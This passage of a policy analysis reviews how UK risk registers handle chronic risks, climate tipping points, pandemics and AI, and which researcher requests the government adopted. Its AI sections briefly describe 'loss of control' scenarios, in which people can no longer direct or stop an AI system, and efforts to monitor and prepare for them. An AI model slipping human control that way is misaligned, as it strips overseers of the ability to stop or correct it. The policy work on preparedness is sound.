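In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, CLTR called the framework a promising step and welcomed the move from a two-year to a five-year horizon for some risks. But it thought a five-year horizon would still miss some "chronic catastrophic and existential risks". It wanted the government to assess these over 15 to 25 years, and suggested they might need their own register. CLTR also repeated the *Future Proof* proposals for a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute. It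 now had a British model for the institute, the Climate Change Committee, which is a statutory body outside government that reports to Parliament.

When the next public register appeared in August 2023, the government had taken chronic risks out of it altogether. The UK Government explained that this made the register more usable for emergency planners, and that chronic risks needed a separate process, which it was still setting up. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) contains ten suggestions:

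1. Cover AI among the acute risks.
2. Write a broader range of pandemic scenarios, including worse ones.
3. Develop scenarios for war between great powers.
4. Assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as their likelihood.
5. Study risks that coincide or set each other off.
6. Name the department and team that own each risk.
7. Give every planned mitigation an owner and a deadline.
8. Explain how the government audits those mitigations and follows up on exercises.
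9. Keep the register adaptable, and link it to the government's strategic goals.
10. Assess chronic risks thoroughly over 15 to 25 years, and include extreme risks.

Most of these points had already appeared in *Future Proof* and Hilton's papers, but the one about war was new. The government had given an attack on a partner outside NATO the highest likelihood score, while publishing no score for attacks on a NATO member or on Britain. CLTR asked what a long war between the United States and China would do to the UK, and what would happen if a hostile state destroyed the pipelines that bring Norwegian gas across the North Sea. By 2026 the government's guide to the register included a warning about sabotage of energy pipelines.

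In December 2023, a year after the framework, the government published an update on its progress. CLTR's *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) was more positive than the earlier two. CLTR welcomed, among other things, a planned survey of public views on risk, which it had previously called for. The Cabinet Office published the first of these surveys in July 2025 and made them annual, so this request counts as adopted. CLTR now asked the government to score chronic risks, register them "over a longer timeframe", and identify where more mitigation was needed. This request no longer specified a number of years or mentioned extreme risks.

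The request was flawed from the start because CLTR tied the longer horizon to "chronic" risks. Chronic risks are slow by definition, but an engineered pandemic in 2040 would be as sudden as one next month. The Lords committee had wanted the longer horizon for unpredictable, low-likelihood and very serious risks as well as chronic ones. CLTR was probably following the government's vocabulary, since the UK Government's project page *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022, updated 2024) traces the separate treatment of acute and chronic risks to the framework. But this wording meant that ministers could respond to a request about catastrophes with a document about slow problems.

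### The same complaint from climate researchers

Climate researchers reached a similar conclusion. *The Security Blind Spot* (Laybourn, Abrams and colleagues, 2024) argued that Britain's security assessments leave out the worst possible effects of climate change. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, published the report in October 2024 with the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative and two other research bodies.

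The authors interviewed 50 officials and experts before the 2024 election. They found that government mostly thought about the direct effects of a hazard, such as illness in a heatwave, and expected these to grow gradually. This view leaves out cascades, in which one effect sets off others. The report cites an estimate that cascading climate effects caused a third of recent British food price inflation. The view also leaves out tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly after warming passes a threshold.

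The two main examples are possible collapses of Atlantic currents. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north. Its collapse would effectively end crop growing in the UK and cause harvests to fail in much of the world. The report says only that a collapse this century "cannot be ruled out". The subpolar gyre is a smaller part of the same system, and its collapse would disrupt weather in the UK and the surrounding region. The report puts the chance of that at up to 45% this century and says it could happen by 2040 or earlier.

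Laybourn and colleagues point out that neither event fits the government's categories. Rising temperature is a chronic risk. The collapse it triggers could take years or decades, which is too slow for an "acute" emergency but much faster than gradual erosion. Afterwards the country would have a new climate, with its own acute and chronic risks.

Britain has a separate Climate Change Risk Assessment, which the law requires every five years. It is meant to help the environment department and others plan for adaptation. It is not written for the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that deals with security, and it doesn't identify the worst outcome for the country. The latest edition mentioned tipping points once, in a passage on future research, and the 2023 risk register did not mention them.

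Laybourn and colleagues blame some of this on economic models, which tend to omit cascades and abrupt changes. They cite central bank models in which 4°C of warming, which many scientists would call catastrophic, reduces the yearly growth rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also think ministers misread scientific caution. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called an AMOC collapse this century "unlikely", a minister might have taken this to mean that it was not worth worrying about. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%.

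The report's central request was for a rapid national security assessment of climate change. The Cabinet Office would lead the assessment, finish it within months, consider a range of worst cases and publish a version. There were two precedents. President Biden ordered an intelligence assessment of climate change within a week of taking office in 2021 and gave the agencies 120 days, and Australia's Labor government commissioned one within six months of taking power. Neither fully matched the request, because both dealt mainly with threats abroad, the American one omitted tipping points and the Australian one stayed secret.

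They also asked for a permanent Centre for Climate and Nature Security, independent of government, to supply intelligence and develop early warnings. They would require major policy proposals to include an assessment of climate-security risks. They backed the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation to abolish the lead-department system, arguing that nobody in government is clearly responsible for a risk like an AMOC collapse.

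The report overstates its case when it says that a high-impact event is still a high risk even when people think it unlikely, which isn't true of a large meteor strike. The argument about the subpolar gyre doesn't depend on this claim, because a risk of up to 45% isn't remote. The report also defines security broadly enough to include food, health and economic opportunity. This makes it easy to show that climate change is a security issue, but harder to say which issues are not.

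### What the government published

The UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025 and described it as its first assessment designed for medium- to long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it together, and it covers 26 risks under seven themes.

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Security | terrorism; organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
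| Technology and cyber security | cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
| Geopolitical | challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution |
| Societal | demographic change; harm to vulnerable people; disinformation |
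| Biosecurity | antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; use of human biological data |
| Economic | global supply chains; new financial systems; skills shortages |

Only 25 of these have an entry. Encryption is on the list with a note that the government's analysis of it is "under review".

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has no fixed horizon. Its entries divide possible developments into short-term and longer-term ones without giving years for either. The only timetable is in a suggested workshop exercise, in which organisations pick several risks, perhaps at random, invent a scenario that combines them, and follow it through rings marked 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years. The 20-year view that CLTR wanted from the government therefore appears only as an exercise for businesses and charities. The instructions tell participants to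 reject nothing as too improbable, but warn against dwelling on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives".

The government also does not score the risks. It argues that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. This is mostly right for likelihood, because climate change is already happening and would always get the maximum score. But it doesn't justify leaving out the size of the harm, which officials could estimate for a given year, as they did in the last Climate Change Risk Assessment. They estimated that eight climate risks could each cost more than £1 billion a year by 2050 with 2°C of warming, which would be a 4 on the register's cost scale. Laybourn and colleagues think such figures are far too low, but even a low estimate gives critics a figure to correct.

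The UK Government does rank the risks by how they connect. Officials mapped which risks make others better or worse and counted the links. Weak international institutions directly affect the most other risks and vulnerabilities. State threats have the most links in total, and affect 11 acute risks, including a military attack on Britain. The map responds to the complaint about cascades and can help officials see which problems have common causes, but it is a poor guide to priorities because every link counts the same. A link from state threats to war adds one to the total, as does a link from a shortage of farm workers to contaminated food. The totals also depend on how officials divided up the list, and would change if they merged fraud with organised crime.

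Without scores, a reader might guess at importance from length. Climate change gets four pages and foodborne disease gets five.

The template for entries in the Chronic Risks Analysis has no field for a risk owner. The main register assigns each risk to a lead department, but the chronic entries list "example mitigations", which the government cautions may not be current policy. The lack of an owner matters because CLTR wanted chronic risks scored and registered in order to find gaps and make somebody responsible for closing them.

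### The climate change entry

The entry on climate change, which follows the template, begins with a definition and the evidence so far. The world has warmed by about 1.3°C since pre-industrial times, sea level has risen about 21 cm since 1900, and average warming will probably reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s unless emissions fall fast. In the UK, 5.5 million homes and businesses are at risk of flooding.

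The next part lists who and what is vulnerable, including older people, coastal areas and firms with long supply chains. The mitigations come next and include the net zero target for 2050, £5.2 billion for flood defences and a £15 million research fund for adaptation. They are followed by a list of side benefits, such as lower costs for the health service.

The part about the future is half a page long. In the short term, people may have to stay at home in extreme weather, more may die in hot summers, and failures in world agriculture "could lead to food shortages". In the longer term, rising seas could disrupt ports and food imports, and data centres could overheat. On the positive side, cities might plan more green space and farmers might grow a wider range of crops. The entry ends with a diagram of links to other risks, such as floods, heatwaves and new pathogens.

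The entry is accurate, and a small charity new to the subject would learn something from it. But it came out nine months after *The Security Blind Spot* and does not mention tipping points, the AMOC or the subpolar gyre. It also gives no size or date for the food shortages, so a planner cannot tell whether to expect a few weeks of empty shelves or a famine. Oddly, the government's guide to the acute register is more specific about the future, and gives an estimate that the number of properties at risk of flooding in England could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050.

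The closest thing to an extreme scenario in the analysis's summary of links is a caption, also without numbers, about engineered pathogens that could overwhelm the health system. The published method has no step for describing a worst case. Harsher scenarios may exist inside Whitehall, since the government mentions tailored versions for policymakers and says that officials used the links to develop more challenging situations for testing policies.

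On the public evidence, the government accepted neither the proposed 15-to-25-year horizon nor the request to include extreme risks. It did consider scoring, since it gave a reason for not adopting it. A separate assessment of long-term risks now exists, but the government had already planned to treat chronic risks separately when CLTR first asked for the longer horizon.

### Sudden events more than five years away

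Neither the register nor the Chronic Risks Analysis covers sudden catastrophes that are unlikely in the next five years but plausible in the next twenty, because the register does not look that far ahead and the analysis is limited to slower-moving risks.

For example, suppose that the subpolar gyre cannot collapse before 2040, and that a constant chance of about 1% a year after that adds up to 45%, the report's highest figure, by 2100. Counting from the start of 2027, the chance of collapse is zero over five years, about 2% over 15 years and about 11% over 25. An official with a five-year horizon would leave the risk out, while one with a 25-year horizon would give it a likelihood score of 4 out of 5. For this risk, a horizon at the upper end of CLTR's range is much more useful than one at the lower end.

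The government can reasonably reply that it now updates the NSRA continuously, so officials can add a danger once it could occur within five years. Departments must also show how chronic risks worsen the acute risks they own, so climate change already affects the scores for floods and heatwaves. Planners also prepare for common consequences, such as disruption to essential services, whatever the cause.

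This works where five years is long enough to prepare and someone notices the danger in time. A department can write an evacuation plan in five years, but it could not rebuild a food supply for a different climate. Laybourn and colleagues also found that the UK lacked adequate early warning for a collapse of the gyre, so officials might add it to the NSRA only after it had begun. The rule on chronic risks doesn't help much, because it applies to acute risks that already have an entry.

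The government has since shown that it can assess dangers of this kind. In January 2026 it published its *National security assessment on global ecosystems*, which treats the collapse of forests, reefs and other ecosystems as a threat to Britain. According to *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the assessment was due in October 2025 and Downing Street reportedly delayed it.

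The assessment has most of what the Chronic Risks Analysis lacks: a reasonable worst-case scenario, dates and a discussion of tipping points. It finds a "realistic possibility", meaning a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, that northern forests and South East Asian coral reefs will start to collapse from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050. It traces the effects from water shortages and failed harvests to migration and war. Britain imports 40% of its food, and the UK Government thinks that without a much more resilient food system, the country would be unlikely to maintain food security if collapsing ecosystems led states to compete for supplies.

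The ecosystem assessment states its uncertainty by giving each main judgement a confidence rating separate from its probability, much as Hilton had wanted for the register. Confidence in the timing of collapse is low. In 2022 the Cabinet Office had refused to assess attacks more than two years ahead because the uncertainty was too high, and in 2025 it avoided probabilities for chronic risks. The ecosystem assessment looks 25 years ahead and gives both probabilities and confidence ratings. However, a chance that something starts "from 2050" has no end date, so nobody could convert it into a score on the register.

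This is close to the assessment that Laybourn and colleagues asked for, with nature as the subject and climate change as one of several causes. Their central request therefore counts as adopted in altered form, though there is no public evidence that their report prompted it. The proposed centre has made less progress, although the Cabinet Office says the government has commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning of ecosystem decline, which would do part of the centre's work. Another group made a similar request in response to the government's 2025 security strategy. The CCI Project's *From Risk to Resilience* reports a call for a UK Climate Security Intelligence Centre that would serve several departments.

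By July 2026 there was no sign of a revised Chronic Risks Analysis, and the Cabinet Office was still referring planners to the 2025 edition. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced that edition, promised a new one before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029. The register may change sooner, because the Cabinet Office is reviewing the NSRA's method and plans to apply the results from 2027. However, the review's published aims do not include a longer time horizon.

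## Biological risks: what was asked for and what the register now says

An engineered pandemic is probably the clearest example of a sudden catastrophe that could become much more likely over the next twenty years. The biosecurity chapter of *Future Proof*, to which three researchers at FHI contributed, warned that laboratory accidents and biological attacks could be worse than Covid-19. Ord and colleagues were disappointed that the government's 2021 security review barely mentioned either risk and emphasised nuclear weapons much more.

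### The requests

*Future Proof* made four requests on biology:

- One body should be responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat, at £1 million a year. Ideally this would be a new National Centre for Biosecurity, but the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which ministers had just announced, could also do it.
- The government should offer a £3 million prize for clinical metagenomics, a way to identify unexpected diseases.
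- A Biosecurity Leadership Council should bring together officials, academics and companies, and a liaison officer should connect bioscientists with the security services. Together these would cost £1 million a year.
- Companies that make DNA to order should have to check each order for dangerous pathogens. The same standard should apply to imports, and the government should regulate the machines that make DNA.

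In clinical metagenomics, a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. This can identify a disease the doctor did not suspect. Ord and colleagues put the cost at about £100 a sample and thought the method would have shown immediately that Covid-19 was a new relative of SARS. The prize would go to the first group whose software turned the raw data into results a doctor could use. Ord and colleagues claimed that prizes are about ten times more cost-effective than ordinary research projects, partly because competitors overestimate their chances of winning, but cited no source for the figure.

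Maas and colleagues at CSER backed the single body. They also asked the government to update its 2018 biosecurity strategy and say much more about implementation, so that outsiders could hold departments to account.

None of these requests required a change to the risk register. In its 2023 response, CLTR also asked for a broader range of pandemic scenarios, which did require one.

### An influenza scenario with a broader name

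Officials rewrote the pandemic entry after Covid-19. In an internal assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they described the new scenario as more generic and no longer focused on a single disease. They also raised their estimate of its likelihood. In the public version, half the population falls ill, and of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die.

CLTR pointed out that the last two figures came from the government's 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza. It wanted officials to consider possible diseases as well as the effects of past ones. It also quoted the government's influenza modelling group, which had said in 2018 that a fatality ratio above 2.5% "cannot be ruled out".

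CLTR was right that the numbers came from influenza. In its 2025 register, the UK government still says that the main scenario "is based on an influenza-like illness". The same entry contradicts itself by describing a respiratory pandemic with an "unassumed transmission route". The maximum death toll rose from 750,000 in the older influenza scenario to 840,000 in the new one, but population growth is enough to explain the difference. If half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, the first figure implies a population of 60 million and the second about 67 million.

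The modelling group's remark is weaker evidence, because scientists can rule out very little about future diseases and the register deliberately excludes highly unlikely variants. To show that 2.5% was too low for a reasonable worst case, CLTR needed an estimate of how likely a deadlier pandemic is. The existing scenario is also severe, with about six times as many deaths as Covid-19 had caused in the UK by December 2021. The stronger criticism is that the register has numbers for only one kind of pandemic.

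### What a different fatality ratio would do

The number of deaths is the number of people who fall ill multiplied by the case fatality ratio, the share of them who die. The official scenario implies 33.6 million people ill, since 2.5% of that is 840,000. Keeping the number of cases fixed gives the following tolls:

| Case fatality ratio | Deaths in the UK | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
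| 0.25% | 84,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 336,000 | 0.5% |
| 2.5% (official scenario) | 840,000 | 1.25% |
| 5% | 1.7 million | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3.4 million | 5% |
| 20% | 6.7 million | 10% |
| 25% | 8.4 million | 12.5% |

Every row gets the top score for deaths on the register's scale. If other countries fared equally badly, the first row would come close to CSER's lower threshold for a global catastrophe, and the 20% row would reach the higher one.

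In reality the number of cases would not stay fixed, because people would avoid each other and the government would intervene if one patient in five were dying. The official scenario also leaves out these responses, so the rows are comparable with it.

The hospital figures are a bigger obstacle to adapting the scenario. With 4% of cases in hospital, any fatality ratio above 4% means that more people die than are admitted. Planners would need new estimates for beds, mortuaries and workers too frightened to come in, as well as a higher death toll, which is a good practical reason for a separate scenario.

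The register includes a deadlier disease under a separate heading, emerging infectious diseases. There the UK government describes an outbreak of up to 2,000 cases in which up to 25% of patients die, or about 500 people. In this scenario, contact tracers have to track up to 200,000 other people, and they contain the disease.

The two entries roughly match two of the three disease scenarios that the CSER and FHI researchers proposed to the Commons in 2020. The third, a disease that is both uncontained and highly lethal, is missing. The government comes close to including it by warning that failure to contain the outbreak would cause a large epidemic or a pandemic, but it gives no numbers. The disease in the outbreak entry spreads less easily than influenza, so it might never infect half the country, but at a fatality ratio of 25%, a tenth as many cases as in the pandemic scenario would also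 kill 840,000 people.

UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a companion document published in June 2026 despite its date, supplies some of the missing range. It covers health threats over the next five years and also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios. According to Health Business' *UKHSA publishes Health Security Risk Assessment*, it has a separate scenario for a new coronavirus. But its influenza scenario also uses the old numbers, in which just over half the population falls ill and 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care.

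UKHSA seems to consider a pandemic more likely than the Cabinet Office does. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that UKHSA puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% in five years, while the register's range is 5–25%. The two estimates may be compatible if UKHSA's includes milder pandemics. If it refers to scenarios as severe as the register's, the government has two conflicting estimates of the same risk.

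### Attacks, accidents and engineered pathogens

The register groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN) and divides them by scale. The table compares the pandemic risk with the largest scale of attack in the last three editions.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: people ill | 50% | 50% | up to 50% |
| Pandemic: deaths | up to 840,000 | up to 840,000 | none given in the guide |
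| Pandemic: likelihood over five years | 5–25% | 5–25% | 5–25% |
| Pandemic: impact | catastrophic | catastrophic | catastrophic |
| Larger CBRN attack: likelihood over two years | "remote" | under 5% | under 5% |
| Larger CBRN attack: impact | catastrophic | catastrophic | catastrophic |

In 2023, Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* reported the likelihood as "remote", which means a chance of 5% or less on the 2025 edition's scale. That edition's list of changes includes neither the pandemic nor CBRN attacks.

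In 2026, the chart in the UK government's guide appears to show the largest attacks as less likely than a national power failure, whereas the two shared a square the year before. Medium-scale attacks appear to have moved from "moderate" to "significant" impact, while their likelihood fell from 5–25% to 1–5%. The guide says only that further evidence strengthened several of the assessments of terrorist and state threats.

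CLTR welcomed the government's recognition in 2023 that a large biological attack could be catastrophic. That recognition is less significant than it seems, because the "catastrophic" band starts at a low level of harm. The register also groups biological attacks with other kinds of attack, so readers can't tell how much of the risk is biological.

The UK government rates accidental releases from laboratories much lower. Its 2025 register gives them a "limited" impact and a likelihood below 0.2% over five years, the lowest band. Those ratings may be reasonable for an accident that infects a few workers, but they do not describe the accident *Future Proof* warned about, one that starts a pandemic.

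Neither of the 2025 edition's two human disease scenarios mentions an engineered pathogen. The disease in the emerging disease scenario comes from animals, and the variations listed for the pandemic scenario are a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. The 2026 guide calls its pandemic "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a disease caused by an unknown pathogen, which could include an engineered one.

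The origin still matters for estimating likelihood, because records of past pandemics are little guide to how often someone might build a new pathogen, and the two-year horizon for attacks excludes anything nobody can make yet. The government names engineered pathogens in its Chronic Risks Analysis but does not score them there.

### Five routes of transmission

The clearest change since Covid-19 concerns how a disease spreads. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in July 2026 that its pandemic scenario had been based on influenza, and said its approach now includes all five main routes of transmission. The UK government's March 2026 pandemic strategy lists these as respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes.

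In the part of the strategy that covers England, the UK government promises to write and test response plans for all five routes of transmission in advance. This improves on having a single influenza plan, because masks do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise the country has held, used an imaginary enterovirus instead of influenza. Its designers kept the details secret so that participants would have to respond as they would in a real crisis.

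The plans are unfinished. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the 2026 register, says the exercise tested a respiratory plan for health and social care. Officials still have to adapt it for other kinds of disease, and they intend to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" that would work for any pandemic pathogen.

Covering five transmission routes also addresses only half of CLTR's complaint, because a plan can cover every route and still assume that 2.5% of patients die. The March 2026 strategy repeats the figure of 840,000 deaths. The review of the assessment's method is due to consider additional scenarios, so the request for worse pandemic scenarios counts as considered but not publicly adopted.

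### What the government did outside the register

The government has gone further in meeting the requests that did not depend on the register. In 2023 it published a new Biological Security Strategy, which aims to make the UK resilient to biological threats by 2030. The strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats to people, animals and plants, the wide definition CSER had wanted.

| Request | Position in July 2026 | Uptake |
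|---|---|---|
| Updated strategy with more on implementation | New strategy and regular progress reports | Adopted |
| One responsible body | Cabinet Office coordinates several lead bodies | Adopted in altered form |
| Leadership council and liaison officer | Expert panel on responsible innovation | Adopted in altered form |
| Metagenomics prize | Direct funding for hospital sites | Adopted in altered form |
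| Compulsory DNA screening | Guidance, with legislation under consideration | Adopted in altered form |

CSER's request for an updated strategy was the most fully met. The UK government names a lead for each of the strategy's 15 outcomes, and its July 2026 report compares earlier commitments with what departments have done and sets aims for the next year. CSER deserves little of the credit, because ministers had announced a review of the old strategy before CSER made its submission. The government says it is on track to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028, but this is its own assessment, and readers can't fully check it because some of the work is secret.

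The government has not created the single body that *Future Proof* proposed, a small organisation that would set biosecurity strategy and be accountable for the whole subject. Nine departments, agencies and units lead on the 15 outcomes, and senior officials meet every quarter to coordinate them. The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. Its name resembles that of the centre in *Future Proof*, but it is mostly a programme to build laboratories. The laboratories are worth having, and cost far more than anything *Future Proof* proposed on biology, but they do not establish who is accountable if nobody prepares for a particular threat.

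The 2023 strategy provided for a leadership council, but the July 2026 report mentions neither a council nor a liaison officer. The nearest equivalent to the council is a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel of outside experts, chaired by Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser who criticised the two-year horizon. The UK government still lists among its aims for the coming year a "coordinated and strategic approach" to working with industry and other outsiders on biosecurity, so the council's main job seems to remain undone.

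Metagenomics is the best example of the UK government adopting a goal but choosing its own way to reach it. The government paid hospitals to use the technique instead of offering a prize. By July 2026 its network had grown from 10 to 18 NHS sites, which were setting up metagenomic services for severe respiratory illness, and it planned to reach 30. The average time to diagnosis was seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The government has also run competitions for biosecurity research, but these fund promising bids rather than paying only for results, as a prize would.

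Direct funding was probably the better choice once the technique worked, because a prize for software would not have put the technique into hospitals. But the system is still small. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a national platform that checks the results for outbreaks received about 900 samples, or roughly five a day. It found a likely cause of disease in over 90% of them, but most of these causes were presumably familiar microbes. *Future Proof* called for catching a new disease in its first few patients, and the system could do that only if one of them were treated at a participating hospital.

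DNA screening has moved more slowly. The UK government has issued guidance for companies that supply synthetic DNA and for their customers, but has not made it law. In the year to July 2026 the government surveyed how widely suppliers and customers had adopted the guidance, and planned to decide within the next year whether to make it legally binding. *Future Proof* had allowed for self-regulation first, with regulation to follow if coverage was incomplete.

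Incomplete coverage is a serious weakness because, even if nine companies in ten screen their orders, a buyer who wants to avoid screening can go to the tenth. A national law would not fully solve this unless it also covered imports, as *Future Proof* had proposed.

In July 2026, the Starmer government also committed to looking at options for legislation to carry out the strategy's recommendations, including measures against the misuse of AI in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". That government has since left office, so any bill now depends on its successor.

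## Artificial intelligence: the attempt to get it onto the register

Pandemics were on the public register long before the researchers began to criticise it. AI first appeared in August 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, and still seems to have no scenario of its own. The researchers were slow to ask for one. Early on, they mostly asked for people who understood the technology to be brought into government.

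### From tracking progress to emergency powers

Three people contributed the AI chapter of *Future Proof*: Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of FHI, and Jade Leung, who advised OpenAI on governance and sat on CLTR's board. The chapter divides the dangers into misuse, accidents and structural risks, such as mass unemployment or a few companies becoming too powerful. It cites a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040, and treats such a system as an extreme risk if its goals do not match human ones. Ord and colleagues made five requests:

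- The government should build its own capacity to measure and anticipate AI progress, at £600,000 a year.
- It should place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, at £1.5 million a year, through a scheme like TechCongress, which does this for the US Congress.
- Britain should keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, promise not to run cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems, and press for an international agreement.
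- The government should stress-test its computer and AI systems, particularly in defence, from development to retirement, at £200,000 a year.
- The Ministry of Defence should define lethal autonomous weapons in roughly the way other countries do.

None of these would have put AI on the risk register, and neither would CSER's own call for the government to monitor AI progress. It was sensible to call for monitoring first, since an official can't write a scenario about a technology that nobody in the department follows.

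The request about weapons was a good test of the register's time horizon. The ministry called a system autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, choose a course of action without human oversight, and act to bring about a desired state. Ord and colleagues objected in 2021 that this definition was almost meaningless because nothing under research or development could meet it. Five years later, commercial AI agents arguably do all three. The two-year horizon that officials were using in 2021 was too short to cover that change, which a five-year horizon would just have covered.

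In its 2023 response to that year's register, CLTR complained that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the government accepted that AI posed both chronic and acute ones. It gave the modest examples that AI might make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse, which is as much a reason to revise existing entries as to add a new one.

CLTR's later requests were about what happens during an emergency. In 2024 it asked for a system for reporting AI incidents, because the science department had no central picture of them, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. In September 2025 it published 34 proposals for a planned AI bill. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a framework modelled on the government's approach to biological security. Its four aims are to anticipate threats, prevent them, rehearse the response, and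 have the legal power to respond. Companies would have to report serious incidents. In a crisis, ministers could demand information from an AI company, direct its actions and, if necessary, restrict access to its models. CLTR also wanted the government to publish an AI Security Strategy to match the biological one.

Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without new powers the government would be "scrambling to find levers" when it needed action within hours. He presented the package as a plan for a world where stricter regulation had not happened and dangerous models were more widely available than anyone would like. A government that does not want to regulate AI models can accept such a plan more easily, but the plan does little to prevent an emergency.

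Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) made a similar proposal in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They called for plans for "loss of control" emergencies, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. CLTR has since begun work on a prototype "observatory" to detect signs of loss of control in systems already in use. Longterm Wiki lists the observatory among CLTR's projects for February 2026.

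### How AI became a chronic risk

The government's position was closer to the researchers' at first than it was later. In July 2021 the Cabinet Office listed AI, along with nuclear and biological risks, as an example of a catastrophic risk that needed its own plans. Two months later, in the National AI Strategy, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of general AI that was not aligned with human values.

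The government named AI in the foreword to the 2023 register and discussed it with the chronic risks. Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond, but CLTR welcomed the promise of a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

The 2025 register also treated AI as a chronic risk and left the detail to the Chronic Risks Analysis. The UK Government gave AI four pages there, the same as climate change, under the title "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". Like the other chronic risks, AI has no score and no named owner in that document. A year later the Cabinet Office again discussed AI under "longer term challenges", and its main concerns were jobs, social trust and deepfakes.

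The change of label had practical consequences because a catastrophic risk gets its own operational plan, while a chronic risk gets an entry in a reference document. A department may still have a plan for an AI emergency, but AI is no longer one of the government's usual examples of a catastrophic risk.

### The science department's own register

The central team started work in autumn 2023 as the Central AI Risk Function, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It keeps a separate register of AI risks to national security, the economy and society.

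Neither the Conservative government nor its Labour successor appears to have published this register. The Conservatives promised to do so. When asked how many risks were on it, a minister gave Parliament no number but said that publication would begin in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Labour took office that July, and in December Lord Vallance, by then a minister, said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

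In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied that ministers kept all the scenarios under review, that the 2025 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT's register already included loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

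This is the most informative official statement on the subject, because it confirms that officials have written such scenarios. It also weakens the possible defence that loss of control is too vague for the public register, because DSIT can describe it well enough to put it on another government register. However, DSIT may use a lower standard of evidence than the NSRA, and nobody outside government can check.

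An MP also asked DSIT that February how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. In a March reply recorded on Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that many experts took the possibility seriously and described the research the government was funding, but gave no definition. Without a shared definition, departments could use different meanings of loss of control when assessing the risk.

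In a February 2024 answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament, the minister Saqib Bhatti said that the central team found an owner in government for each risk on the AI register, while DSIT handled measures that cut across departments. He added that regulators were already acting within their own fields. This is much like the lead-department system for the NSRA, except that ministers have not promised to plan for every risk on the AI register or to share it with local emergency planners. A council planning for the failure of an AI system that its hospitals depend on would probably have no existing work to build on.

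The UK government abolished DSIT in 2026 and divided its work among three departments, including the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office takes on AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. If the AI risk register went with them, the Cabinet Office now holds both it and the NSRA, and moving a scenario from one to the other would be fairly simple.

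### AI in the July 2026 register

The 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online. Several are digital: cyber attacks on data centres, a water company and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Another new risk is interference in elections and public debate.

None of the new risks is an AI scenario. In its guide to the edition, the UK government classes AI as a chronic risk and says it monitors how AI affects the risks already listed. Its example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. The digital failure scenario is probably the closest to an AI accident, since a faulty update to a widely used model could presumably also cause an outage. But that scenario is about systems that stop working, and the researchers are mainly worried about a system that keeps working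 and does something harmful.

The register includes AI only as something that makes other risks worse. This partly addresses CLTR's 2023 complaint, because departments must now show how AI and other chronic risks worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, and cyber attacks and disinformation were two of CLTR's three examples.

The scoring makes it hard to see whether this requirement has any effect. Infosecurity Magazine gives the new cyber attacks on data centres, water and police a likelihood of 5–25%. If AI raised the two-year likelihood of one of these attacks from 6% to 24%, its score would stay at 4, and a reader comparing two editions would see no change.

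Separate entries also don't account for one AI system, or one person using many copies of it, attacking several targets at once. Each of the three attacks has a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. Together they could kill up to 600 people, which is "significant" on the same scale, and more might die if the police could not respond properly to a water shortage. The government advises organisations to consider emergencies that coincide, but each published score covers only one event.

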